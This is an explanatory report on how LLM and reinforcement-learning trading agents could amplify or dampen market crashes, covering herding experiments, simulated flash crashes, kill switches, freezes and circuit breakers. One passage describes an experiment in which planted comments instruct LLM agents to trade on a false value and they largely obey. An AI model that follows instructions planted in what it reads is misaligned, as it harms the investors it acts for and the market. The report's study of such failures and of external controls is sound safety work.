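*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a still higher correlation, 0.70, between the errors of ten LLM agents betting on questions with two possible answers. Together, the ten were about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. They were all right or all wrong more often than independent forecasters would be. The paper attributes the correlation to preference optimization, the training step that steers a model towards answers people prefer. Most commercial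 language models go through some version of it.

### Copying others and following the same signal

Agents that reason alike don't necessarily copy one another. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested copying directly in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with four language models. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Eight traders act one at a time, each with a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They can see the earlier trades, and a formula updates the price after each one.

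In one version of the experiment, ignoring the signal is never profitable. The models followed their signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, the price reacts so slowly that joining the majority is sometimes profitable. There the models followed their signals 97% of the time and the professionals 51%. The models never copied the majority, although doing so would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions.

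Models told to act as profit-maximizing professional traders behaved much as before. But when told that copying was the best choice at that moment, they copied in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Hansen and Lee use the second prompt as a stand-in for the fine-tuning a trading firm would probably do. If they are right, models in commercial use may lose their reluctance to copy.

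Some of the models traded against the crowd. In one session, after four sales had helped push the price down to 15.52, two agents chose to buy even on a bad signal. One agent's stated reason was that a bad signal still left a 30% chance of the asset being worth 100, so its expected value was 30. This reasoning ignores what the four sales implied about other traders' signals. The same mistake would help stop the fall in a market full of forced sellers, but the agents would lose money if the bad news were real.

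Following a private signal protects the market only when the signals differ. If each signal has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of eight independent signals are wrong is about 6%. If all eight traders rely on one shared signal, there is a 30% chance that all of them are wrong. Agents that read the same news feed are closer to the second case, even if they don't copy one another.

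A quirk of one model can have the same effect. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, made the wrong trade every time. Many accounts running that model would have made the same mistake at the same time. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave similar results whatever the colours.

### When the best choice depends on other investors

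An investor in a falling market also has to guess whether others will sell. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper of 2026, studied this problem in a fund with 50 investors. Thirty of them decide at the same time whether to redeem a share for 1 or stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stay bear the cost. If W investors redeem, staying pays

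2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

θ is the strength of the fund's investments, between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems but 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Whatever the others do, redeeming is better when θ is below 0.5 and staying is better when it is above 0.77. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do.

Some of the investors were Q-learners, simple reinforcement learners that keep a running estimate of what each action pays. Each built up its own estimates over 500,000 rounds, yet all 30 ended up redeeming when θ was below about 0.56 and staying when it was above.

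Anand and colleagues then made the return random while keeping its average the same, so that the fund sometimes paid nothing to those who stayed. The Q-learners now redeemed together even in some cases where θ was above 0.77 and staying was the better choice. Each default had hit everyone who stayed, so they all learned to avoid staying and rarely tried it again. Some of Dou and colleagues' programs similarly gave up profitable trades after bad luck. Agents from separate firms could learn this kind of avoidance at the same time without copying one another, because a crash would hurt them all.

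Small differences in information stopped the Q-learners from all acting alike. In a version without the gamble, each Q-learner received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. Near the threshold, some redeemed while others stayed, although more redeemed than theory predicts.

The LLM investors were 30 copies of one DeepSeek model, with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero. They still disagreed when the best choice depended on what the others did. At θ = 0.55, copies that expected the others to stay also stayed, while those that expected withdrawals or guarded against the worst case redeemed. The gamble hardly affected them, because they compared average returns. When each copy received its own reading of θ, each redeemed if its reading fell below a threshold. In one run at θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, only because their readings differed.

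Agents that share a model may therefore still place different orders. The copies made the same choice when the problem had a standard solution, but different choices when nothing in the prompt indicated what the others would do. Anand and colleagues did not mix Q-learners with LLM investors, or one language model with another, so the results don't show how these different kinds of agents would affect each other.

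### How AI traders could steady a market

The case that AI traders can steady markets is stronger than warnings about similar models suggest, partly because people often destabilize markets themselves. In a classic experiment, people who can calculate a share's value still often push its price far above that value before the price collapses. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran 19 such markets with people and others with 20 copies of a single language model. The share was worth 14 in all 30 rounds.

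The average price in the human markets typically differed from the share's value by about 21 units. The typical gap was 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 with GPT-4o, and about 5 with GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models. (These figures are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.) Grok-2 and Mistral Large still produced modest bubbles that burst.

Ross and colleagues added sudden changes in true value to their simulated market, from 100 to 120 and later to 90. At first, the market contained only traders who bought and sold at random. As LLM agents replaced them, the price stayed closer to the true value for each of the three models tested. When every trader was an LLM agent, the average gap between price and true value was between 1.3 and 2.1. The model with the lowest benchmark score kept the gap smallest because it traded most heavily against mispricing.

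Buyers like these were missing from the simulated flash crashes described earlier, where traders who knew the asset's value acted too slowly. In the runaway stop-loss example, buyers who took 1,000 shares for each dollar the price fell cut the loop gain from 1.2 to 0.8. If 400 agents each bought 2.5 shares per dollar, they would supply all of that buying. Correlation helps in this case because the agents' small purchases add up when they buy together.

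All of this depends on the agents knowing roughly what the asset is worth, and in a real crash few traders can be sure of that. Henning and colleagues told their agents in the prompt that each share would convert into 14 units of cash at the end, and Ross and colleagues gave theirs an estimate of the true value every round. Agents do worse when they have to discover the right price by trading. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested agents in a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post offers, and found that prices settled less well than in markets of people.

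Ross and colleagues also gave agents misleading information about value. In every round, all agents read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With neutral comments, every order pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading ones, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. In markets made up entirely of LLM agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

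The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures obedience. Ordinary news doesn't contain such instructions, though a manipulator's post could. Each condition had only three runs. Every LLM agent in a given market also used the same model, so the experiment shows how copies of one model can fail together, but not whether agents from different firms would. If they did, they would amplify a fall instead of steadying the market. In the stop-loss example, 400 agents that each sold 2.5 shares for every dollar the price fell would raise the loop gain from 1.2 to 1.6.

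### Why the experiments disagree

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments gave agents different information and allowed their trades to have different effects.

| Experiment | What each agent knew | What its trades affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Its own signal, independent of the others | The price, one trade at a time |
| Anand and colleagues | The fund's strength, exactly or with a private error | The payoff of investors who stayed |
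| Henning and colleagues | The share's exact value | The price, through bids and offers |
| Ross and colleagues, 64 scenarios | The same scenario as every other model | Nothing |
| Ross and colleagues, simulated market | An estimate of value and, in some runs, the same comments | The price, in proportion to the average order |

The information agents had explains much of the contrast. They steadied the price when each had a good estimate of value, and they made different choices when their private signals differed. They failed together when they all read the same false claim. The task also matters, because calculating a value has one right answer, while guessing what others will do may have several.

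The wording of the prompt also changed how agents behaved. Hansen and Lee's models started to copy when the prompt identified copying as the best choice. In the fund experiment, fewer LLM investors redeemed when the prompt left out all mention of money and investing. An agent's behaviour under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave under a customer's instructions.

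The design of these experiments ruled out some kinds of crash. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, only one trader acted at a time, so simultaneous selling was impossible. Agents in Henning and colleagues' markets could not borrow, so no lender could force them to sell. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, a large sale moved the price by a fixed amount per share, and buyers never ran out. None of these experiments combined shared news, borrowed money and a thin order book, the conditions under which correlated selling would do the most harm. *Agentic Trading* notes a lack of evidence on how large numbers of agents affect markets, so it remains unknown how similarly agents from different firms would act in a real crash.

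### Diversity depends on the whole population

A developer can make an agent slower or more cautious, but not diverse, because diversity depends on how agents differ from one another. Suppose 400 agents place orders with a pairwise correlation of 0.1, and one firm then makes its agent completely independent of the rest. The effective number of independent agents rises only from 9.78 to 9.83, so the market is hardly any safer, though the firm may have given up some profit to make the change.

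Ross and colleagues point out that each firm has an incentive to use the most capable model, even if everyone would be better off with a mixture of models. Hall has warned of a "monoculture" in which firms lose the financial incentive to use alternative models, according to *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying*, a 2026 opinion article in Advisor Perspectives.

Using a mixture of models would make agents less likely to sell at the same time, but only to a limited extent. Ross and colleagues attribute the similarity between agents partly to a shared model family and partly to a shared environment, such as common news. Suppose the model family accounts for 30% of the variance in each agent's orders, the environment for 10%, and influences unique to the agent for 60%. If all 400 agents use one model family, they count as 2.5 independent agents. If they are split equally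 among four families, they count as 5.7. Even if every agent had its own model family, they would count as only 9.8, because they would still read the same news.

Mixing different agents does not guarantee a stable market either, because a mix is safer only if some agents buy when others sell. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets, each with four copies of all six models. Prices stayed close to the share's value in two of them, but the third produced a clear bubble. In the Bank of England's simulated flash crashes, the worst falls happened only when two different kinds of fast trader were present.

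A platform or model supplier with thousands of accounts has more influence than a single developer, because it can observe and change a whole group of agents. It could send the same test headline to copies of every agent and add up their orders. If nearly all the copies sell, it could give accounts different news sources or delay their orders by random amounts. Delays don't reduce the total sold, but they give buyers time to arrive. Customers whose orders were delayed longest would get worse prices, so the platform would need to disclose the delays and assign them fairly.

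Only a supervisor could do the same across competing firms. Anand and colleagues recommend that supervisors collect data on the types of AI that investors use and how developers trained them. Ross and colleagues propose auditing correlation across populations of models, and raise the possibility of requiring firms to disclose where their models come from. According to Advisor Perspectives, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that advanced AI did not yet present a systemic risk, but that the risk could increase rapidly. The committee asked regulators for further work on AI agents in financial markets.

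A register of the models firms use would be a start, but it would be a poor guide to behaviour, since copies of one model can trade differently and different models can trade alike. Supervisors would learn more by giving every large firm the same confidential scenarios and collecting the orders its agents would place. The scenarios should include a false headline and a steep fall without any news, because correlation on ordinary days may be a poor predictor of correlation in a crash. Supervisors would also need to repeat the exercise when a popular model is replaced, as many firms may upgrade in the same week.

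The supervisor could then add up the orders and compare the total with the number of shares buyers are likely to want. If the agents would try to sell far more than that, the firms could cap or stagger their orders without retraining any models.

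## Can limits and halts outside the model keep agents from deepening a crash?

A firm that can't predict how its agents will behave alongside others can still restrict what they can do. It can put ordinary code between the policy and the market to block orders. The code checks prices, orders and holdings, so it works the same way regardless of what the policy has learned or what headline a language model has just read.

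### Layers of control

| Control | Who runs it | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order cap | Trading firm or broker | An order above a set size | Blocks the order |
| Position cap | Trading firm or broker | An order that would take a holding past a set size | Blocks the order |
| Loss limit | Trading firm or broker | A loss of a set size | Stops the agent or sells its position |
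| Automatic freeze | Trading firm or broker | An unusually fast fall in price | Blocks new orders for a set time |
| Kill switch | Trading firm or broker | A decision by a person or a monitoring program | Cancels waiting orders and stops the agent |
| Circuit breaker | Exchange | A large price move | Pauses or restricts everyone's trading |

A cap on order size does little without a cap on the total traded over some period, because an agent that can't sell 2,000 shares at once may be able to sell 500 shares four times. A cap on how much the agent can hold also limits how much it can sell later, as long as it can't sell short.

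On 1 August 2012, as Wang and Saxena recount, the trading firm Knight Capital's software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Code for a function that Knight had abandoned years earlier had become active again on one server, and nothing outside the trading software stopped the orders. A kill switch that a person has to trigger would have helped Knight, but it is too slow for a flash crash like the one in May 2010.

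American exchanges apply a circuit breaker called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) to individual shares. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012. According to the LULD Plan's website, no trade may take place outside a band around the average trade price of the previous five minutes. For most shares above $3, the band is 5% either way if the company is in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, and 10% otherwise. When the best offer drops to the bottom of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. According to the Federal Register (2024), the bands deal with extraordinary volatility, while the pauses allow for more fundamental price moves. LULD applies only between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m.

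A separate rule halts the whole American stock market. As Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

### How three language models traded one position

Wang and Saxena tested several of these controls on simulated LLM agents. They first measured how three models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each, and the model had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

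In every description, the model managed 300 shares and could own up to 600. Each description gave the latest prices, the model's gain or loss, and one of nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. The shares belonged to one of three large companies. In half the descriptions the model had just bought its shares, and in the other half the shares had already lost 3%. Half the descriptions also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

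DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. They nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its shares had already lost 3%. Gemini bought in up to 67% of cases after some falls when its shares were new, but sold in up to 33% when they had lost money. DeepSeek can therefore both start and amplify a crash, while an agent that ignores price falls, like Luna, can only start one.

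### A market with up to 800 agents

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock, in steps of one second. Each share is always worth $100. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. Selling 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents when prices have been volatile.

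Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, at its own point in the cycle. That interval is the decision time Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents, a popular published design. At each decision, the agent buys, sells or holds with the probabilities measured earlier, without calling a language model. Each sale is a single order. The researchers ran the market with between 0 and 800 agents, 50 times per setting, and reused the same random price movements across settings.

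Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks arrives:

- A false headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents and by itself lowers the price by 0.1%.
- An outside seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which by itself lowers the price by 2.6%.
- An outside seller sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. This "outside crash" by itself lowers the price by 9.2%, about as far as in 2010.

In this market, the size of a fall depends on how fast traders sell, because value traders buy more shares per second only when the price is further below value. Selling 220,000 shares in five minutes means selling 733 a second, and value traders buy that many only when the price is about $9.20 too low. A group of 400 agents owns 120,000 shares, as many as the smaller outside seller, but after the headline they sell within one four-minute cycle. If their orders arrived at a steady rate, the price would fall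 by about $6. It falls by 9.6% on average, probably because the orders arrive in irregular blocks of 300 and the price impact grows as the market becomes volatile.

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more in every run. The change is abrupt because value traders can absorb the sales only up to a certain rate.

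The outside crash tests whether agents deepen a fall they did not start. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the average drawdown rose from 9.2% to 17.3%, and with 800 it reached 23.7%. In one run, the price had already dropped to about $91 before the agents' sales pushed it to $82. Luna agents made no difference, and 400 Gemini agents deepened the fall to 10.8%.

Faster agents made the crash worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the drawdown reached 35.9%. In a five-minute crash, an agent that decides every 240 seconds has one or two chances to sell, while one that decides every 60 seconds has about five. A firm that speeds up its model to respond better to emergencies could therefore deepen a crash.

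### What each control changed

Wang and Saxena then switched on controls one at a time. The freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually fast fall. The hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. A third control lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it. The table gives the average drawdown with 400 DeepSeek agents.

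| | False headline | Smaller sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| LULD pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Checking headlines works only against false headlines, because in the other two cases the agents react to the price. Even against false headlines, the check has to work for nearly all the agents. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the false headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs.

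The hard limits work well against price shocks because DeepSeek mostly sells after its shares have lost money, and by then the limit has stopped it. They work less well against the headline, which makes agents sell before they have lost anything. The market still crashed in 6% of the runs with the headline.

The freeze worked against all three shocks. It begins when the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its usual one-minute movement. In a market this calm, that is only about 20 cents on a $100 share, so the freeze stops most of the agents' orders from reaching the market. It wouldn't catch a slower decline, such as ten cents a minute for an hour, which would take $6 off the price. The hard limits cover that case.

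The exchange pause was the weakest of the controls that respond to prices. It never began in the 300 headline runs, which covered the three models with 200 or 400 agents, because its price band is set around a moving average that falls along with the price. Suppose a share is steady at $100 for a minute and then falls evenly to $92 over four minutes. Its average over the five minutes is $96.80, so the bottom of a 5% band is $91.96, which the price never reached. In the outside crash, trading paused twice per run on average, but the agents' orders queued and went ahead afterwards.

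The real rule differs from the simulated one in ways that partly offset each other. The real rule's reference price moves only in steps of at least 1%, so the band can lag behind a fall and start a pause sooner. But Wang and Saxena compare their market to a thinly traded stock, and most such stocks have a 10% band, which would start a pause later than the simulation's 5% band.

### Stopping an agent or selling its position

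The worst results in the experiment came from loss limits that sold the agent's shares instead of stopping the agent. At the same 3% threshold, these stop-losses turned 400 of 450 shocks into crashes that cut the price by more than half, through the same feedback loop as in the earlier stop-loss calculation.

Here the loop gain is extreme because the agents are alike. If they all bought at around $100, they reach a 3% loss near $97. Selling their 120,000 shares there would lower the price by about $48 even if the market stayed as liquid as on a calm day, and value traders have little time to respond. The 50 shocks that did not end in collapse may be the runs in which Luna agents faced the smaller sale, which lowers the price by only 2.6% and which Luna agents don't add to. Real investors buy at different prices and choose different thresholds, so a real cascade would probably be milder.

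With both the freeze and the stop-losses switched on, the outside crash still became a collapse in all 150 runs, because the stop-losses were designed to bypass the freeze. A firm that combines two controls needs to check which takes priority.

An owner may still prefer a stop-loss, because a limit that only stops the agent from trading leaves the owner holding the shares and doesn't cap the loss if the price keeps falling. Selling is safer for the owner if few others do the same, even though the market is safer when agents stop trading.

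### True bad news and false alarms

A halt could also trap investors in a company that really has lost value. To test this, Wang and Saxena lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price still settled within 0.1% of the new value, because the value traders moved it there.

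This test favours halts because the bad news arrived once and value traders knew exactly how bad it was. Shares in a company heading for bankruptcy may instead fall 8%, then another 20%, then to zero. An agent that stopped trading at a 3% loss would leave its owner with worthless shares unless a person took over. The broker would need to tell the owner promptly that the agent had stopped, and let the owner sell by hand.

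The freeze also interrupts trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Gemini agents were halted more often because they traded more, and two sales in the same minute can trigger the freeze. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations cut these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. The freeze still protected the market well, with every drawdown within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents. A broker would have to weigh this protection against the interruptions, since customers whose agents stop twice an hour may look for a broker without a freeze.

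### What published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena also examined 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents, published between 2023 and 2026. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model. Seven designs have public code, and none of that code enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is only a number that the model writes into its report. QuantAgent's paper describes an agent that monitors risk, but the released code doesn't include that agent.

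These gaps matter because anyone can connect such code to a brokerage account. They are weaker evidence about agents already in use. None of the seven code releases can place an order, so their developers had little reason to build an emergency stop, and a broker may add its own limits. The ratings of the papers also cover only what each paper mentions. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. That figure covers all uses of AI in banks, of which trading is a small part.

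### How much the simulation can establish

The experiment comes from a preprint, and no other group has yet reported repeating it. Wang and Saxena varied their assumptions across 15 versions of the market. In every version, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the outside crash by at least 3.5 percentage points, and the freeze and hard limits brought the drawdown back to within 1.1 points of its level without agents. The researchers also let Luna make live decisions after the headline, at prices that its own sales had moved, and the market crashed as often as it had with the measured probabilities.

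The number of agents needed to cause a crash is less certain. When agents traded on cycles of different lengths, between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% with 600. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400. Both results support spreading out agents' orders, but only when there are few agents. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash.

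The effect of the controls depends on assumptions that all these versions share. The share's value stays fixed during all the shocks in the table, so every fall is a pricing error that a halt can only help to correct. The value traders know that value, always have money and never panic, so the price recovers as soon as the selling stops. In a real crash, buyers may wait until they know why the price is falling, and stopping some sellers would not bring them back. Both outside sales also end within ten minutes, no longer than a freeze lasts, so the main results don't show what happens when agents resume trading during a longer fall.

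The simulation has only one asset, so agents can't sell something else to cover a loss. They also don't borrow, and none of them is a market maker. The controls apply to every agent, whereas real firms would adopt them at different times. If only half of the 400 DeepSeek agents had the controls, the other 200 would still trade freely, and in the simulation 200 free agents deepened the outside crash to 13.8%. The headline would still cause a crash in roughly nine runs out of ten. A broker can avoid this problem for its own customers by applying the same controls to all its accounts, but it can't control accounts held elsewhere.

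### When the halted agents were the buyers

Stopping the simulated agents helped because most of them made falls worse. A freeze that stops buyers deepens a fall, as firms' own pauses did in May 2010, and ordinary code that blocks all new orders stops buyers along with sellers.

One of Wang and Saxena's variations, run for another purpose, shows how much a freeze could deepen a crash. With half as many value traders and no agents, the outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 18.4%. If LLM agents had been doing half of the value traders' buying, and a freeze had stopped them as the price began to fall, the crash would have reached about the same 18.4%, slightly worse than with 400 unrestricted DeepSeek agents. This is a realistic possibility, because in several experiments in the previous section, language models bought underpriced shares when they had a roughly accurate estimate of the shares'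 value.

The position cap blocked Gemini agents from buying after some falls, because each agent already owned the maximum of 300 shares. With both controls on, Gemini agents traded 4.1% of their holdings per calm hour instead of 9.8%. Raising the cap to 600 shares restored their normal trading and changed the drawdown under the hard limits by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the tighter cap had added almost no safety.

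A better freeze might block only sales, or only orders that trade immediately against existing bids, and still let an agent post bids. A market maker could keep quoting in smaller amounts instead of withdrawing. The position cap would then limit how much an agent could lose by buying into a genuine decline. Wang and Saxena did not test such a rule. Its weakness is that a market maker that can buy but not sell will soon reach its cap and have to stop bidding anyway. A firm running a market maker therefore has to decide in advance how much loss it will accept to stay in the market.

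### Circuit breakers in real markets

An exchange halt stops buyers and sellers together, which avoids the problem of removing only one side. But critics object that traders who know the market will close after a 7% fall may hurry to sell once it has fallen 6%, while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Vereckey describes a model by Hui Chen of MIT and three co-authors of how a circuit breaker can affect prices before it halts trading. During a halt, investors can't adjust their holdings when news arrives, so owning shares through one is risky. As the market approaches the threshold, some investors want to own less. The price has to fall further to attract buyers, and this brings the halt closer. In the model, the circuit breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile when the market is already weak.

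Chen and his co-authors then looked at trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the threshold for a halt, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose faster close to the threshold. This pattern fits the model, but the effect of a nearby halt is hard to separate from that of the crisis itself, because a market that has dropped 6% in a day is usually volatile anyway.

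The American market-wide halt occurred only once before 2020, in October 1997, and then four times in ten days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Researchers disagree about what happened as prices neared the threshold. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that the falls were large and seemed to accelerate towards it. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' trade body, used detailed trade and quote data and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Afterwards, selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper. Exchanges have an interest in that conclusion, but trade and quote data are more precise evidence than the shape of a price chart.

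*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile and the gap between bids and offers was wider just after trading resumed, but that buyers returned, especially for the shares that had fallen most. The halts did not reverse the decline. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reported that the S&P 500 still lost 7.6% and 9.5% on the first two days with a halt. Unlike the falls in the simulated market, these were a response to real bad news, which a pause couldn't change, though it could give investors time to think.

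China had a worse experience with the circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016, which had a threshold of 5%. The breaker halted the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. Chen argues that the threshold was too tight for a market as volatile as China's, so ordinary bad news was enough to push prices close to it.

Learned agents could make the magnet effect stronger. A reinforcement-learning agent that repeatedly gets stuck with falling shares during simulated halts may learn to sell before they begin. A language model may have learned the 7% rule from its training text. The agents in Wang and Saxena's market could not anticipate a halt, because they followed fixed probabilities that did not change as one approached. A firm can keep the threshold of its own freeze secret from other traders or vary it at random, but an exchange has to publish its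 rules.

### A market-wide halt for faulty AI models

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a new safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that could restrict or halt all trading when defective AI models make prices collapse. She suggested exploring the idea in the Bank of England's simulation work with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, but did not present it as a plan. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* also reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the Bank in January, saying its "wait-and-see approach" to AI exposed the public to potentially serious harm.

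Existing circuit breakers stop trading whatever the cause, so a new halt would be useful only if it acted on something they miss. In the simulated headline crashes, selling spread over several minutes never set off the exchange pause. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these falls, but Chen's model and the Chinese experience suggest that it could also draw the market towards a halt more often. Chen recommends that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading and not rely on price alone. For AI agents, that evidence might be a sudden increase in sell orders from many accounts that use the same model, which brokers or model suppliers could see before the exchange does.

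A halt that applied only to AI agents would let everyone else keep trading. The exchange would need to know which orders come from such agents, and someone would have to decide whether a fixed rule that trades on a learned forecast counts as one. The halt could also remove buyers, as a firm's own freeze can. Other traders would know that a large group of sellers was waiting to return, which would give them a reason to sell first, as traders did in 1987 when they knew that portfolio insurers had more to sell.

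Stopping the whole market avoids those problems but also stops people with ordinary reasons to trade. A pause alone doesn't repair a faulty model. In the simulated LULD pauses, the agents' orders stayed in the queue and went ahead when trading resumed. To be useful, a market-wide halt would have to give firms time to cancel such orders, identify the agents at fault and switch them off before the market reopened.

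## What would have to be shown, and what do the rules require now?

A market-wide halt acts only after agents have started selling. To keep an unsafe agent out of the market, a supervisor needs a claim about the agent that someone can check. "It does not contribute to crashes" is too vague because it does not specify how large a fall counts as a crash, which market the agent trades in, or how many other firms run similar agents.

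### Four claims about an agent

A developer could make the promise precise in four ways, from weakest to strongest:

- Rate cap: the agent never sells more than a stated number of shares in any minute.
- One-market claim: adding the agent to one specified market raises the probability of a crash on a given day by at most δ (delta).
- Market-range claim: the same is true in every market within a stated range, such as all markets with at least a certain number of bids.
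- Joint-adoption claim: the same is true in all those markets when up to k firms use such an agent.

If P(j, M) is the probability of a crash in market M on a given day when j firms use the agent, the joint-adoption claim is

P(j, M) − P(0, M) ≤ δ, for every M in the range and every j from 1 to k

Setting k to 1 gives the market-range claim, and narrowing the range to a single market gives the one-market claim. The rate cap is the easiest to guarantee because a few lines of ordinary code outside the policy can enforce it. But it limits only the agent, and a crash also depends on buyers and other sellers.

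Suppose an agent may sell at most 500 shares a minute and does so on 2% of days, including every day when other traders sell heavily. Value traders buy 1,000 shares a minute for each dollar the price is below $100, so sales of 5,000 shares a minute lower the price by $5, which counts as a crash. Without the agent, other traders sell at least 5,000 shares a minute on 0.1% of days. On another 0.1% of days they sell between 4,500 and 5,000, and the agent's additional 500 cause a crash on those days too.

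The table compares this market with a thinner one, where everyone else trades a tenth as much, and with the original market when ten firms run the agent and all sell on the same days.

| | Fall caused by the agents alone | Crash days without agents | Crash days with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original market, one firm | $0.50 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Thinner market, one firm | $5 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Original market, ten firms | $5 | 0.1% | 2% |

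Every agent keeps to its cap throughout. If δ is half a percentage point, the one-market claim holds in the original market but not in the thinner one, so the market-range claim fails for any range that includes both. The joint-adoption claim fails for ten firms even if the range contains only the original market. A supervisor also can't work out the joint effect by adding up individual test results, because ten firms that each add 0.1 points alone add 1.9 points together, not one.

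A rate cap also does not prevent harm that involves no selling. A market maker with a cap of zero could still deepen a fall by cancelling its bids.

Even the stronger claims depend on choices that a developer could make too favourably. A developer can reasonably leave thin markets out of the range if the firm keeps the agent out of them, but a deep market can become thin within a day, as the E-mini market did in May 2010. The developer also has to state whether it assumes that other firms run copies of the same agent or any agents that have passed the same test. Copies are easier to simulate, but a test on copies would miss combinations like the fast momentum trader and fast market maker in the Bank of England's model.

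### When the price ought to fall

Some steep price falls are correct. If a company worth $100 a share loses a fifth of its value overnight, its price should drop to $80. If a crash were defined as any fall of 5% or more, an agent that sold on this news would have contributed to one. The simplest way to pass a test based on that definition would be to build agents that never sell after bad news.

Agents that refuse to sell would harm other investors. Suppose enough of them refuse that the price takes an hour to fall to $80, and 50,000 shares trade on the way down at an average of $90. The buyers overpay by $500,000, which goes to the sellers. The agents' owners get none of it, because they still hold their shares at the end of the hour.

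A better definition counts only the part of the fall that goes below fundamental value. If the price touches $74 before settling at the new value of $80, the excess is $6, or 7.5% of that value. An agent that sold at $90 helped the price reach the right level, while one that sold at $76 pushed it further below. Wang and Saxena could measure this excess when they lowered their simulated share's value by 8%, because they had set the value themselves.

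In a real market, nobody can observe fundamental value while the price is falling. Black (1986), in *Noise*, suggested calling a market efficient if the price is more than half of value and less than twice value. By that standard, $100 and $74 are both acceptable prices for a share worth $80. Later prices help a little in judging whether a fall reflected a change in value. A fall that reverses within minutes probably had little to do with the company, but good news can also cause a recovery. A fall caused by forced selling can also become permanent if the low price stops the company from raising money it needs.

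An agent has to decide whether to sell before any of that evidence arrives. Suppose that 80 of 100 sudden falls follow true bad news, the other 20 result from forced selling, and the agent identifies the cause correctly 80% of the time. It recognizes 16 of the 20 forced falls but also mistakes 16 of the 80 justified ones for forced selling. If it declines to sell whenever it classifies a fall as forced, half of its refusals delay a justified fall.

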